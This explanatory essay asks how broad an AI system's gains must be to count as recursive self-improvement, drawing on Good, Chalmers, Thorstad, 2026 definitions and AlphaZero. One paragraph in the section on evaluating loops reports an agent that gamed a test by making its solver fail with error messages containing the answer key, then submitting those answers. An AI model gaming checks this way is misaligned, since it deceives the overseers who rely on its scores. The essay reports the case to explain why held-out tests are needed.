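# Narrow versus general gains as a requirement for recursive self-improvement

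## Improvement loops and the question of breadth

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system helps to make a better AI system, which then helps to make a better one still. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965, and for decades it remained theoretical. Today AI agents speed up the code that trains other models, edit their own tools and run machine-learning experiments overnight, and people use the term for all of this. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of 1,250 recent papers, lists four quite different activities called "self-improvement": revising an answer before giving it, training on self-generated data, rewriting an agent's own code, and doing AI research.

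Most of these systems get better at one thing. A loop may speed up a single calculation or raise a score on a set of programming problems without improving anything else. Whether this counts as recursive self-improvement depends on the definition. Researchers at METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found so many definitions that they decided not to use the term in a technical sense. They note that everyone agrees it involves feedback from the abilities of models to the improvement of models. Some writers require nothing more, while others require faster-than-exponential growth or development without people. These definitions differ on the strength of the feedback and the role of humans, but breadth is a separate matter, since a loop can be strong, fully automatic and still very narrow.

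### One loop, step by step

A small example is autoresearch, an open-source project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, which the explainer *karpathy/autoresearch* walks through. It involves two models. (A model is a trained neural network, and its weights are the numbers that it learned in training.) One model works inside a coding agent and does the experimenting. The other is a small language model that the agent is trying to train well. The loop runs like this:

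1. Propose. The agent edits the training program, for instance by changing the shape of the small model.
2. Run. The computer trains the small model with the edited program for five minutes.
3. Score. A test measures how well the small model predicts text that it did not train on.
4. Keep or discard. If the score beats the previous best, the edit stays and the next proposal builds on it. Otherwise the old program comes back.

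The loop then repeats. Karpathy's loop ran 700 experiments this way, according to *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*. The improver is the part of such a system that proposes changes, which here is the coding agent. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, use the word more broadly to mean the whole mechanism that proposes, judges and applies a change.

*When AI builds itself*, an essay from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a similar test. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged roughly a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. Each run speeds up only the training code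 and leaves Claude itself unchanged. The increase from threefold to 52-fold came with the newer models that Anthropic had trained in between.

### What a loop can change

Both of those loops work on a program outside the agent. A loop can also work on the agent itself, which consists of a model and a scaffold (many authors say "harness"). The scaffold is the code, prompts, tools and memory that turn the model into a working agent. Some loops change only the scaffold and keep the model frozen, meaning its weights stay the same. For example, a coding agent might write itself a new search tool. A well-known case is the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that edits its own source code. Other loops change the weights through training. The model attempts a batch of problems, a checker picks out the correct solutions, and further training on those makes similar solutions more likely.

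*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the field this way, describing scaffold changes as faster and easier to reverse, and weight changes as slower but more stable. Some systems combine the two. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that changes the weights, the scaffold and the solutions to tasks together.

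Changing a model's weights does not necessarily produce broader gains than changing the programs around it. New weights may help with only one board game, while a better memory tool in a scaffold may help with every long task the agent takes on.

### Better at the task, or better at improving

A task gain is different from a gain in the capacity to improve. Someone who bakes bread every Sunday might spend a year adjusting one recipe by guesswork, adding a little more water or using a hotter oven. The loaf gets better, which is a task gain, but her way of finding the next adjustment stays the same. If she then buys a kitchen scale, starts a notebook and changes only one thing per loaf, she raises her capacity to improve. Next Sunday's bread may be no better, but she will now get further with an unfamiliar recipe in four weekends than she would have before.

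Liu and colleagues write one round of a loop as

X<sub>k+1</sub> = I<sub>k</sub>(X<sub>k</sub>; Φ<sub>k</sub>)

where X is the thing under change, Φ the feedback and I the improver. In most systems I is the same in every round, and X can get better for a long time under a fixed I. The loop becomes recursive in their sense when the improver is itself among the things that change, and when later rounds run on the revised version. Even then the revised improver need not be a better one.

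What would "better" mean here? Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, offers a criterion in terms of work, roughly the amount of computation. Let w<sub>t</sub> be the least work that system t needs to produce an improvement of a given size over itself. There is a recursive gain if system t helped to make system t+1 and if

w<sub>t+1</sub> < w<sub>t</sub>

or if the successor manages a larger improvement for the same work. Recursive self-improvement, for Sunehag, requires such gains to continue along a line of systems. The words "over itself" carry much of the weight. Suppose one version scores 50, its successor scores 70, and the target is 80. The successor will probably get there sooner, because it has 10 points to go where its predecessor had 30, and it may be no better at finding improvements.

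If work comes in whole steps and an improvement of the given size initially takes w<sub>0</sub> steps, that number can fall at most w<sub>0</sub> − 1 times. After that, recursive gains can continue only if the improvements get bigger or the systems start from different information.

### Four answers to "how broad must the gain be?"

On the most permissive view, any lasting gain counts as recursive self-improvement. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) defines the term as a process in which a system takes part in modifying itself, keeps the modifications, and uses the revised version for later tasks and later modifications. The revised version does not have to be better at making modifications, so a coding agent that gives itself a new tool and then solves more coding problems qualifies, even if the problems are narrow. In *Compile Once, Run Cheap*, Bai, Bai and colleagues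 (2026) apply the term more broadly, to a loop in which a language model writes and repairs control programs for a two-armed robot. The model's weights, prompts and tools stay fixed, and the paper states that the recursion applies to the program, not to the model. The permissive view excludes improvement that does not last, as when an agent corrects an answer three times and then starts the next task unchanged. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) classes that as local improvement.

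Under a stricter definition, recursive self-improvement requires the capacity to improve to increase. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks, defines it as a process in which improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for further improvement. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy made a similar distinction in 2015, which *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) adopts. The weak form improves performance within a fixed framework, with diminishing returns, while the strong form increases the ability to improve. Karpathy's loop is weak as long as the same agent runs it, and so is the robot loop.

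However, this view sets no minimum breadth, so even very limited machines can qualify. One of Sunehag's worked examples is a procedure that looks up binary words in an unordered catalogue and sorts the entries as it goes. With each round, it can find two more words within a fixed work budget, and each round takes less work than the one before. The procedure shows recursive gain several times in a row, although it can only find words in a catalogue.

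Other writers tie recursive self-improvement to general ability. Cunningham's *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) quotes a 2007 passage in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI that redesigns itself, held that "true recursive self-improvement" would show up only after a system had reached "significant holonic understanding and general intelligence". Strictly, this makes general intelligence a precondition, which is a weaker requirement than general ability rising with each round. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) comes closer to the stronger requirement because it links an explosive transition to superintelligence particularly to systems that improve themselves across an extended range of capabilities. Under that requirement, a model that helps train a successor stronger in mathematics, medicine and programming would qualify. A game-playing system would not, however strong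 it became, and neither would a system that was superb only at improving coding agents. The boundary is unclear because nobody has fixed how many fields a gain must reach to count as general.

The remaining answer requires improvement in only one field, AI research. In a 2025 paper that Cunningham quotes, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson set out the hypothesis that systems able to replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company would start a runaway loop. Anthropic uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. A system could meet either description even if it were hopeless at law or poetry, while a general assistant that improved in those fields but not at building AI would meet neither.

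How much this answer covers depends on what AI research involves. Anthropic reports that Claude already matches or outperforms skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in choosing what to pursue. Recursive self-improvement has therefore begun if speeding up part of the work is enough, but not if the system must do all of it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) uses the term in the first sense, for AI that contributes to faster AI development. In a newsletter that Cunningham quotes, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark accepts both meanings and calls them "prosaic" and "maximalist".

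Requiring research ability is different from requiring a rising capacity to improve, though the two can look the same because AI research is the work of improving AI systems. The catalogue search meets only the second requirement, since it improves itself but could not improve anything else.

### What to ask of each case

To decide which answers a given system satisfies, we need to know what improved, how far the gain transferred, and whether the improver itself got better.

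An improvement loop reports a score, but that score can rise without any broader gain in ability. One cause is overfitting, in which the changes suit the particular tasks in the test or merely got lucky on them. If 100 equally good versions of an agent each have an even chance of solving any task, their average score on a 100-task test will be about 50, but the best version will score about 62 by chance. A loop that keeps the best version will record a 12-point gain, but on 100 new tasks that version will drop back to around 50.

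The other cause is reward hacking, where the system raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an agent that had to build a solver for a task it could not solve honestly. The agent built a solver that deliberately failed with error messages that contained the answer key, then read the messages and submitted the answers. In the research the article draws on, stronger models showed this behaviour more often and in subtler forms.

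The usual protection is a held-out test, made of tasks that the loop never used to choose among changes. In the robot experiments of Bai and colleagues, the model practised on one set of table layouts and saw the results. A second set stayed hidden from the model, but scores on it helped decide when a program was good enough to stop, so that set was not fully held out. The researchers therefore froze each program before drawing the layouts for a final test. They also isolated the model from its other runs, having found that models with command-line access would otherwise read earlier work. Fresh tasks protect less against reward hacking, because a flaw in the scoring can carry over to them.

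Their controls also address whether a loop succeeds because of the number of tries it gets. Programs that the model repaired from a previous version beat programs it wrote from scratch in all eight campaigns, but in only five of the eight when the comparison allowed for picking the best of several attempts. *Dalek* (2026), a paper on agent design, cites a similar result for scaffolds by Wang and colleagues. With equal feedback and computing budgets, automatically rewriting the scaffold did not consistently beat giving an agent more computation per task, and the gains carried over to held-out tasks only to a limited extent.

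A gain transfers if it persists when the task, programming language, model or whole domain changes. It can transfer well across one of these and not at all across another. The frozen robot programs that Bai and colleagues tested for reuse succeeded in 148 of 150 trials on new layouts with no model in charge, and in 147 of 150 when a cheap model from a different company called them. The programs therefore transferred very well across layouts and models, but these results provide no evidence about tasks for which nobody had written a program. The study never produced a passing program for three of its seven tasks.

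Whether the improver got better is the hardest question to answer, because a rising task score cannot settle it. Researchers have to start the old and new improvers from the same system, with the same budget, and compare what each produces. Liu and colleagues report such a comparison for MetaRSI-v1. In the second round, the updated improver added 7.2 points and the original added 4.9. Over five rounds the totals were 26.2 and 20.7, so the update helped. The gain per round still shrank for both improvers, and the experimenters counted the resources spent on the update separately, so the comparison understates what the advantage required.

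*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) sets a further test for robots, one that MetaRSI-v1's comparison does not cover. A revised improver must teach the robot better and also revise itself, once with the knowledge it has gathered from earlier repairs and once with that knowledge frozen. The version made with the knowledge must outperform both the version made without it and the improver that produced it.

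## General intelligence or the capacity to improve: Good, Chalmers and their critics

Comparisons between an old and a new improver, like the one for MetaRSI-v1, measure the capacity to improve, not how many subjects a system has mastered. The case for measuring that capacity began with Good, before any of these systems existed. He defined his machine as general, but his argument depends very little on that generality.

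### Good's argument in steps

Good set out the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, and reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. An ultraintelligent machine is therefore better than any person at designing machines.
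3. It can therefore design a machine better than itself.
4. The new machine is a better designer again, so the process repeats.

Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He covers step 3 only briefly, and the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) supplied the missing reasoning in *The Singularity*. A machine that is better than people at designing machines can produce a better one than people can. If people produced the first ultraintelligent machine, it is no better than the best machine people can produce, so it can produce a machine better than itself.

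Good's definition covers law, poetry and chess, but none of those appears in the four steps. Every step would still hold if the machine were hopeless at law, but the argument would fail at step 2 if it were hopeless at design, even if it surpassed everyone at everything else. The definition's generality matters to the argument only because it guarantees that the machine is good at design.

At step 4, the loop continues only if each new machine is better at designing machines. Good's machines meet this condition because they are better at everything. A narrow designer, however, might produce stronger and stronger chess programs, none of which could design anything. So the narrow version of the argument needs an extra premise, that each machine must improve its successor's ability to design machines.

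### Chalmers's self-amplifying capacity

Chalmers first restates Good's argument by treating intelligence as a measurable and comparable quantity. The key premise, which he calls the proportionality thesis, is that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He thinks this is perhaps the most promising premise to challenge. It would fail, for example, if more intelligent systems were not better designers.

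He then drops intelligence from the argument altogether, since many researchers doubt that there is any single thing of that name. In its place he puts any specific capacity that one can compare between systems. Let G(x) be the level of that capacity in a system x, and let G′(x) be the highest level of it in any system that x could create. If the capacity is programming, G(x) is how well x programs, and G′(x) is how well the best programmer that x could build would program. The capacity is self-amplifying, starting from people, if two conditions hold:

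- G′(people) > G(people), so people can create a system that has more of the capacity than they do.
- For any two systems a and b in the line that follows, if G(a) > G(b), then G′(a)/G′(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b).

The second condition applies the proportionality thesis to a single capacity. If one system programs 10% better than another, it must be able to create programmers at least 10% better than those the other can create.

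The explosion follows by multiplication. Let δ be the ratio G′(people)/G(people), which is greater than 1. People build a first system with δ times their own capacity. By the second condition, the best system it can build has at least δ times the capacity of the best that people can build, or at least δ<sup>2</sup> times the human level. After n generations, the capacity is at least δ<sup>n</sup> times the human level. If δ is 1.1, a hundredfold rise takes 49 generations.

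An explosion in G might not matter, because G might be useful only for producing more G. Chalmers therefore adds a correlated capacity H, such as some kind of reasoning, which rises as G rises. H need not rise as fast as G, as long as a high enough G puts any level of H within reach. If a hundredfold rise in H takes a thousandfold rise in G, it needs 73 generations at the same δ, compared with 49 for a hundredfold rise in G alone.

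Chalmers's restated argument does not require general intelligence. General intelligence can serve as G, H or both, but his own example uses programming ability for G and a specific reasoning ability for H. A system whose overall intelligence was far below the human level could begin the process if it could create a significantly more intelligent successor that could do the same. His theoretical example is Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the rewrite is an improvement. Chalmers adds that people are the clearest case of a system with this ability and that less intelligent systems may not have it.

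Breadth matters again because of H. If programming ability exploded while the ability to do science or solve social problems stayed the same, the explosion would be rather uninteresting. Chalmers calls this a correlation obstacle and regards the size of the correlations between G and H as an open question. He softens the requirement, since a system with high G need not have H itself if it can create other systems that do. For example, an expert programmer with no medical knowledge might build an excellent diagnostic system.

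Chalmers is more doubtful about narrow systems when he discusses safety and considers AI that people deliberately limit, such as systems that only answer questions and have no goals of their own. He writes that the best path to intelligence may run through general intelligence, and that any explosion involving limited systems would be "correspondingly limited". His formal argument allows for a narrow starting point, but he does not predict that a narrow system would get as far as a general one.

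He also allows for two capacities that are self-amplifying only together. For example, if producing good successors takes both programming skill and judgement about what to build, neither capacity is self-amplifying alone, but the pair can be. This permits a middle position in the debate over breadth, on which a gain must cover every capacity that improvement uses but need not extend to others.

### A toy model of the coupling

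A small model separates the breadth of a gain from its effect on later gains. Let s be a system's skill at its tasks and r its skill at improving. In each round, task skill rises by r, and improving skill rises by some fraction c of the gain in task skill:

s<sub>t+1</sub> = s<sub>t</sub> + r<sub>t</sub>

r<sub>t+1</sub> = r<sub>t</sub> + c(s<sub>t+1</sub> − s<sub>t</sub>)

The number c is the coupling between the two skills. If s starts at 0, r starts at 1 and c = 0, the system gains one point every round. This is the case of the baker who adjusts her recipe by guesswork, and it matches what Yudkowsky called non-recursive optimisation, in which one component improves a different one. The term appears in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), where Yampolskiy set out his weak and strong forms.

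With c = 0.5, s rises by 1 in the first round, so r rises by 0.5 to 1.5. In the second round s rises by 1.5 to 2.5, and r rises to 2.25. In the third, s reaches 4.75, which is less than two points ahead of the uncoupled system. After ten rounds the lead is more than a hundred points. The gain in s always equals r, so the second equation simplifies to r<sub>t+1</sub> = (1 + c)r<sub>t</sub>, which is growth by a constant factor, as in Chalmers's argument.

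The equations contain no term for how many subjects s covers. A system with c = 0 could gain a point per round across law, medicine and coding and never speed up. Breadth can even slow the loop down. Suppose the system spreads each round's gain evenly over five skills, and only coding helps it improve, with a coupling of 0.5. The overall coupling is then 0.1.

| Case | s after 3 rounds | s after 10 rounds |
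|---|---|---|
| No coupling, c = 0 | 3 | 10 |
| Gain spread over five skills, one of them coupled, c = 0.1 | 3.3 | 15.9 |
| Coupling starts at 0.5 and halves every round | 4.4 | 20.5 |
| Constant coupling, c = 0.5 | 4.75 | 113 |

When coupling halves each round, improving skill still rises every time, so each round meets the stricter definition of recursive self-improvement. But r levels off at about 2.4, and after that the system gains about 2.4 points every round. Someone who watched only three rounds could hardly distinguish this case from the one with constant coupling.

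Liu and colleagues' figures for MetaRSI-v1 look more like a fading coupling. In the second round, the updated improver added about 1.5 times as much as the original, the ratio that a coupling of 0.5 would produce. Had the coupling stayed constant, the updated improver would have gained about 2.6 times as much as the original over five rounds, but it gained about 1.3 times as much. Five rounds of one system are weak evidence, and test points are a crude measure of skill, but judging by the second round alone would have greatly overestimated the updated improver's advantage.

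*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) contains a fuller model of the same kind, which covers all of AI research and development, including how successor systems are trained and deployed. Its "recursive gain" term, which is similar to c, is the effect of stronger AI research capability on later research productivity. Only part of that gain may survive the full development process. Two other terms cover the delay before a capability improvement speeds up research and the growing difficulty of further improvement as capability advances. All of these affect whether the feedback takes hold and how quickly it shows. A narrow gain with a short delay could matter sooner than a broad one that has to wait for the next training run.

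### How many skills does improvement take?

The toy model treats skill at improvement as one number. An old objection is that "intelligence" is only a label for average ability across a great many mental tasks. On this view, brains and computers perform those tasks by combining specialized modules, and a system that innovates across a wide range probably needs thousands of good ones. There would then be no single part to work on. Even a project focused on learning itself would have to get better at hundreds of particular kinds of learning, one after another.

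The objection is mainly a reply to Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes how a single project might pull ahead of the whole world within days or months. If better software helps everybody write better software, that project gains little on its rivals. This seems right, but it only concerns whether one project can outpace the others. If every developer in the world had a coupling of 0.5, recursive self-improvement would speed them all up without any one project pulling ahead and taking over.

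The claim about modules does bear on how broad the gains must be. If improvement draws on thousands of separate skills, getting better at one hardly raises r, and c is close to zero for every narrow gain. Some skills may also act as bottlenecks. Suppose r equals the lower of two skills, coding and judgement about which changes are worth making, and both start at 1. A loop that raises only coding, even to 100, leaves r at 1.

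The computer scientist Ernest Davis raised a different objection in his review of Bostrom's book. He attributed to Bostrom the assumption that intelligence has a well-defined, one-dimensional value, and doubted that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, replied in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* that Bostrom doesn't need a single scale. MIRI quotes Chalmers's version, which uses programming ability instead, and finds it more plausible than Bostrom's own formulation. For MIRI, the important questions are whether improvements to a capacity such as programming help improve it further, whether those improvements speed up or keep stalling, and whether other abilities rise along with it or lag far behind.

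This answers Davis's objection about measurement, but it is a weaker reply to the objection from modules, because MIRI concedes that programming ability may consist of several abilities, such as efficiently searching for code that meets given constraints and efficiently testing the candidates. The dispute is then about how many skills improvement requires, since a narrow system can complete the loop with a few, but only a nearly general one can if it takes thousands.

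MIRI does give a reason to think that many abilities are not on the list. A system that cannot see could still work on computer vision as a research problem, so its builders would not have to solve vision first. In MIRI's account, the breakthroughs that matter are the ones AI needs before it can automate the most useful work in computer science. A self-improving system would also have more reason to acquire electrical engineering than impressionist painting, because engineering serves a much wider variety of goals. It could end up superhuman in some fields and worse than a beginner in others.

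Events since then have weakened one premise of the modular view, that people are bad at writing software that writes software. Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the company previewed its coding agent, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an explainer from DeepLearning.AI. One training process produced Claude's coding skills along with its knowledge of law and medicine; engineers did not assemble them module by module. If that is how skills arise, the thousands of modules are much less of an obstacle, and today's most capable improvers are broad systems anyway. But the share of code that a model writes is not an estimate of c. Something else could still limit progress, plausibly the gaps that Anthropic reports in choosing what to pursue.

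The skills needed for self-improvement also need not belong to one system. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), an economics paper, considers an AI whose goal is to make paperclips and which could make more if it were more capable. The AI could research its own improvement, but it would improve faster by building a specialist AI to do the research, because of the division of labour. The paper assumes that an AI can improve itself only in this way. In this model, the AI that does the research is narrow by design, and the general AI benefits from its work.

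*From AGI to ASI* likewise includes division of labour and specialisation among several AI agents as one of three mechanisms for recursive improvement. It uses "self" in a structural sense, to mean only that the process refers back to itself. Good's argument fits this reading too. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes his idea as a feedback process in technological development, which can run through AI agents, people, automated tests and computers without any program rewriting its own code.

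When self-improvement involves several systems, the breadth of any one of them is a poor guide to whether they can improve themselves together. One narrow program might only speed up the training of a second, which writes code, including better versions of the first. Together they would improve themselves, even though each is specialized. This would still require evidence that gains in each program improve the other. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* cautions that a change to one component does not necessarily improve a system's general research ability, and that a larger role for AI does not by itself demonstrate a sustained process of improvement.

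### Do the gains keep coming?

Everything in Chalmers's argument depends on δ staying above 1 by a decent margin. He considers three ways in which it might not:

- People may already be close to the upper limit of intelligence.
- Higher levels may exist, but people may be unable to create anything at those levels.
- Returns may diminish, so that each generation improves on the last by less and less.

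Chalmers finds the first unlikely, since it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to hit the ceiling. He argues against the second by pointing to abilities such as programming, where people seem able to build systems that surpass them. He takes diminishing returns most seriously of the three. In his example, a 10% increase in intelligence leads to a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. These increases compound to a total of about 21%, however many generations follow.

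He replies that small differences in design ability can have very large effects. The difference between Alan Turing and an average person is modest on the scale of possible minds, he argues, but Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing of importance. A 10% gain might therefore bring breakthroughs that make the next gain larger than 10%. The comparison supports a large jump in what a better designer produces, but it is weaker support for a series of such jumps, because Turing did not design a better designer than himself, which an intelligence explosion requires at every step.

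In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the hypothesis that self-improving agents will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. Focusing on growth, he argues that the hypothesis rests on growth assumptions without enough support, and that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom overcomes the case for scepticism.

A singularity hypothesis, as *Against the singularity hypothesis* sets it out, specifies a quantity, claims that its growth will accelerate, and claims that the acceleration will lead to a discontinuity in human history. Thorstad's criticism concerns the general intelligence of artificial agents, so someone can accept all of it and still believe that a coding agent has made itself better at improving coding agents. The system with a halving coupling, for example, gets better at improving itself in every round but never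 takes off. Likewise, a narrow loop that got faster a few times in a row does not refute Thorstad.

Chalmers agrees that both sides have a burden of proof. Opponents should say where they think the argument breaks, and proponents should show that it does not break there. He expects the most likely obstacle to be motivation, because people or their AI successors may decide not to build the next system. He claims only a prima facie case for the proportionality thesis and supports it with examples, not measurements. Thorstad's charge that the support is thin therefore seems a fair criticism of the 2010 argument. Measured gains from actual self-improvement loops could supply some of the missing evidence if they continued over enough generations.

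Speed gains complicate the distinction between narrow and general gains, because a system that runs twice as fast does everything twice as fast but acquires no new ability. Chalmers distinguishes speed from intelligence and describes a separate "speed explosion", an idea he traces to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff and to Yudkowsky. Suppose that AI designers need two years, as they experience time, to double the speed of the processors they run on. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on. Without physical limits, there would be infinitely many doublings within four years. Chalmers suggests that a limited rise in intelligence combined with a large rise in speed would bring at least some of the effects of an intelligence explosion.

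Davis objected that running faster only saves time. MIRI replied that saving time is what worries Bostrom. A scientist running a million times faster than a person would do about 115 years of thinking in an hour. MIRI granted that physical work can still delay such a scientist, for instance if the next discovery needs a new particle accelerator.

*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* does not count a gain from better hardware alone as recursive self-improvement. Almost any program performs better with more memory or a faster processor, but this does not make it better at improving itself. Sunehag's criterion also excludes gains from a faster chip, because it counts work, and the chip performs the same calculations in less time. Solomonoff's designers differ in that they produce the faster processors themselves and then use them to design the next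 ones. Their capacity to improve doubles per calendar month but stays the same per calculation. Researchers who compare self-improvement loops should therefore state which measure they are using, particularly as some loops improve almost nothing but speed. In OpenRSI, an example from Liu and colleagues, an agent repeatedly tunes the software that runs a model for its users, while an outside program checks each change and keeps those that pass.

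### How definitions in 2026 treat breadth

The definitions in use in 2026 mostly follow Chalmers in leaving general intelligence out. They differ over what takes its place.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses the automation of research as its standard for recursive self-improvement. Its *Technical primer*, from 30 November 2026, describes a feedback loop in which more capable AI does more research, which produces more capable AI. The primer says people often use "recursive self-improvement" to mean the full automation of this process, with no need for human intervention. The loop involves only AI research and development. AI agents already write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments, and in some projects AI systems propose and test their own ideas. People still set the priorities and judge which results to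 pursue, so the process is not yet fully automatic.

AISI's definition concerns who does the work. The primer leaves the pace open and gives reasons why progress could slow down as well as speed up. A laboratory could in principle run without people even as each new improvement became harder to make than the last.

Hao Wu, Qingsong Wen and colleagues use a different test in their September 2026 survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, which shares its main title with the survey of 1,250 papers. They write that recursive self-improvement aims to turn gains in a system into a stronger capacity to produce later gains, and that repeated optimisation alone does not establish recursive self-improvement. In the toy model, this test requires c to be above zero, so a system that works only on compilers could pass, but a fully automatic laboratory with a fixed rate of progress would not.

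Breadth has a smaller role in that survey. Its criteria cover task gains, better procedures for making updates, and retained capabilities, meaning that a system should keep what it could already do. A coding agent that learned to write faster programs but forgot how to read error messages would do poorly on the last criterion. Keeping old abilities is a much weaker requirement than gaining new ones across many fields.

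Wu, Wen and colleagues conclude that existing systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, improve how they produce later updates, but that no study has established unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement. Two months earlier, *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* had reported that no deployed system had convincingly reached Yampolskiy's strong form. The two findings are compatible because the improvements in producing updates came from experiments in limited settings, not from deployed systems.

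Anthropic's standard is full autonomy, and it treats progress towards that standard as a continuum. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, summarises the stages. Before 2023 people wrote all the code. Chatbots then helped with it, coding agents took over whole pieces of work, and agents now delegate to other agents. In the final stage, agents design and train their successors. The stages are ordered by the AI's autonomy in building AI, regardless of its skill in other fields.

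Company safety policies draw similar lines. The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) compares three of them. Anthropic's threshold is reached when AI replaces its entire research scientist and research engineer workforce at competitive cost, or when automated research sharply accelerates development. Google DeepMind's is reached when AI fully automates a Google team that works on AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. OpenAI places fully automated AI research at its "Critical" level, and one indicator is sustained improvement across model generations in a fifth of the time that equivalent work took in 2024. All three policies specify AI research, but replacing a whole research workforce takes broad skills within that field. OpenAI's indicator is unusual because it directly measures the pace of the self-improvement loop.

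Definitions of recursive self-improvement also appear in narrow fields. *Vision in the Era of Agents* (2026), a paper on agents that work with images, distinguishes three levels above a fixed workflow. At Level 1, an agent changes its approach during a task. At Level 2, a fixed procedure, the updater, uses experience to improve the agent's model or scaffold. At Level 3, experience also revises the updater, and the revised version then updates the agent. The paper uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only for Level 3. A system that only inspects photographs could reach this level. However, Level 3 does not require the revised updater to be better than the old one.

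The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, gives a vaguer definition. Its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* says a system qualifies when it can change its own architecture, training or code in ways that make it "meaningfully more capable", and then uses the improved version to make further improvements. This doesn't specify which capabilities must improve, so a reader thinking of general ability will apply it very differently from one thinking of a coding score.

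The most elaborate scheme comes from 35 Chinese researchers, some of them at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab, who published a roadmap called *The Last AI Built by Humans* in September 2026. One motive for the work is the rising cost of developing advanced models, according to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*. The roadmap has five levels, which The Rundown AI summarises:

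- Level 1: AI carries out upgrades that people designed.
- Level 2: AI diagnoses its own weak spots and decides how to fix them.
- Levels 3 and 4: AI takes over decisions about what the model learns next and how it adapts after deployment.
- Level 5: AI can redesign the improvement process itself.

The ladder ranks systems by how much of the process they control, regardless of how broad their abilities are. A program that could only write sorting routines would be at Level 5 if it redesigned the way it got better at writing them, while a general assistant that carried out upgrades planned by engineers would be at Level 1. Even at Level 5, the top level, people may set the objectives, protect the tests and veto releases, so a system there could fall short of Anthropic's standard.

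The researchers placed 491 papers on the ladder, with 75.4% at Levels 1 and 2 and 5.9% (about 29 papers) at Level 5. They consider coding the clearest route to higher levels because software tests give immediate feedback on changes, while feedback in robotics, science and medicine is slower and more expensive. A paper's placement at Level 5 reflects what its system can change, and sustained gains across successive generations of models remain an open problem.

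## Self-play in a single domain: AlphaZero and Absolute Zero

Board games give feedback at least as clean as software tests, because the rules determine who won. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, is the best-known improvement loop built on such games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how it learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing itself, starting from random moves with no human games to study.

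### How AlphaZero gets stronger

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure. The network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move, along with an estimate of how the game will end. The search uses those outputs to explore possible continuations and then produces its own probabilities for the moves. The loop runs like this:

1. Play. The program plays both sides of a game and runs 800 simulations before each move.
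2. Score. The rules give the result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
3. Train. An update changes the network's weights to bring its forecast v closer to z, and its move probabilities p closer to the search's probabilities π.
4. Repeat. The next games use the new weights.

In symbols, the training step lowers

l = (z − v)<sup>2</sup> − π · log p + c‖θ‖<sup>2</sup>

where the last term discourages large weights θ.

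The loop works because looking ahead usually finds better moves than the network's first guess. Suppose the network gives a knight move a probability of 5%, and the search gives it 60% after exploring what could follow. Training pushes the network's estimate towards 60%. The next search starts from a better guess, so it can spend more of its 800 simulations on promising lines.

AlphaZero trained for nine hours on chess, 12 on shogi and 34 on Go, playing between 21 and 44 million games of each. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's AI chips to generate the games. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, after four hours. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, the fully trained version won 28, drew 72 and lost none.

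Self-play made AlphaZero stronger at each game, but the gains did not transfer between games. DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero for each game, starting from random weights, so the version trained on chess could not play Go. The same learning method worked for chess, shogi and Go with almost identical settings. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that a game player could be both general and strong. That generality belongs to the method, which people designed. Nine hours of chess training did not change the method and had no effect on the shogi run.

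DeepMind's researchers had improved the training method itself earlier, when they developed AlphaZero from AlphaGo Zero. In AlphaGo Zero, a new network took over the self-play games only if it beat the previous best by a margin of 55%. For AlphaZero, the researchers dropped that contest and updated a single network continually. They also changed the forecast of a game's outcome to allow for draws, which Go does not normally have.

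### Absolute Zero: a model that sets its own tasks

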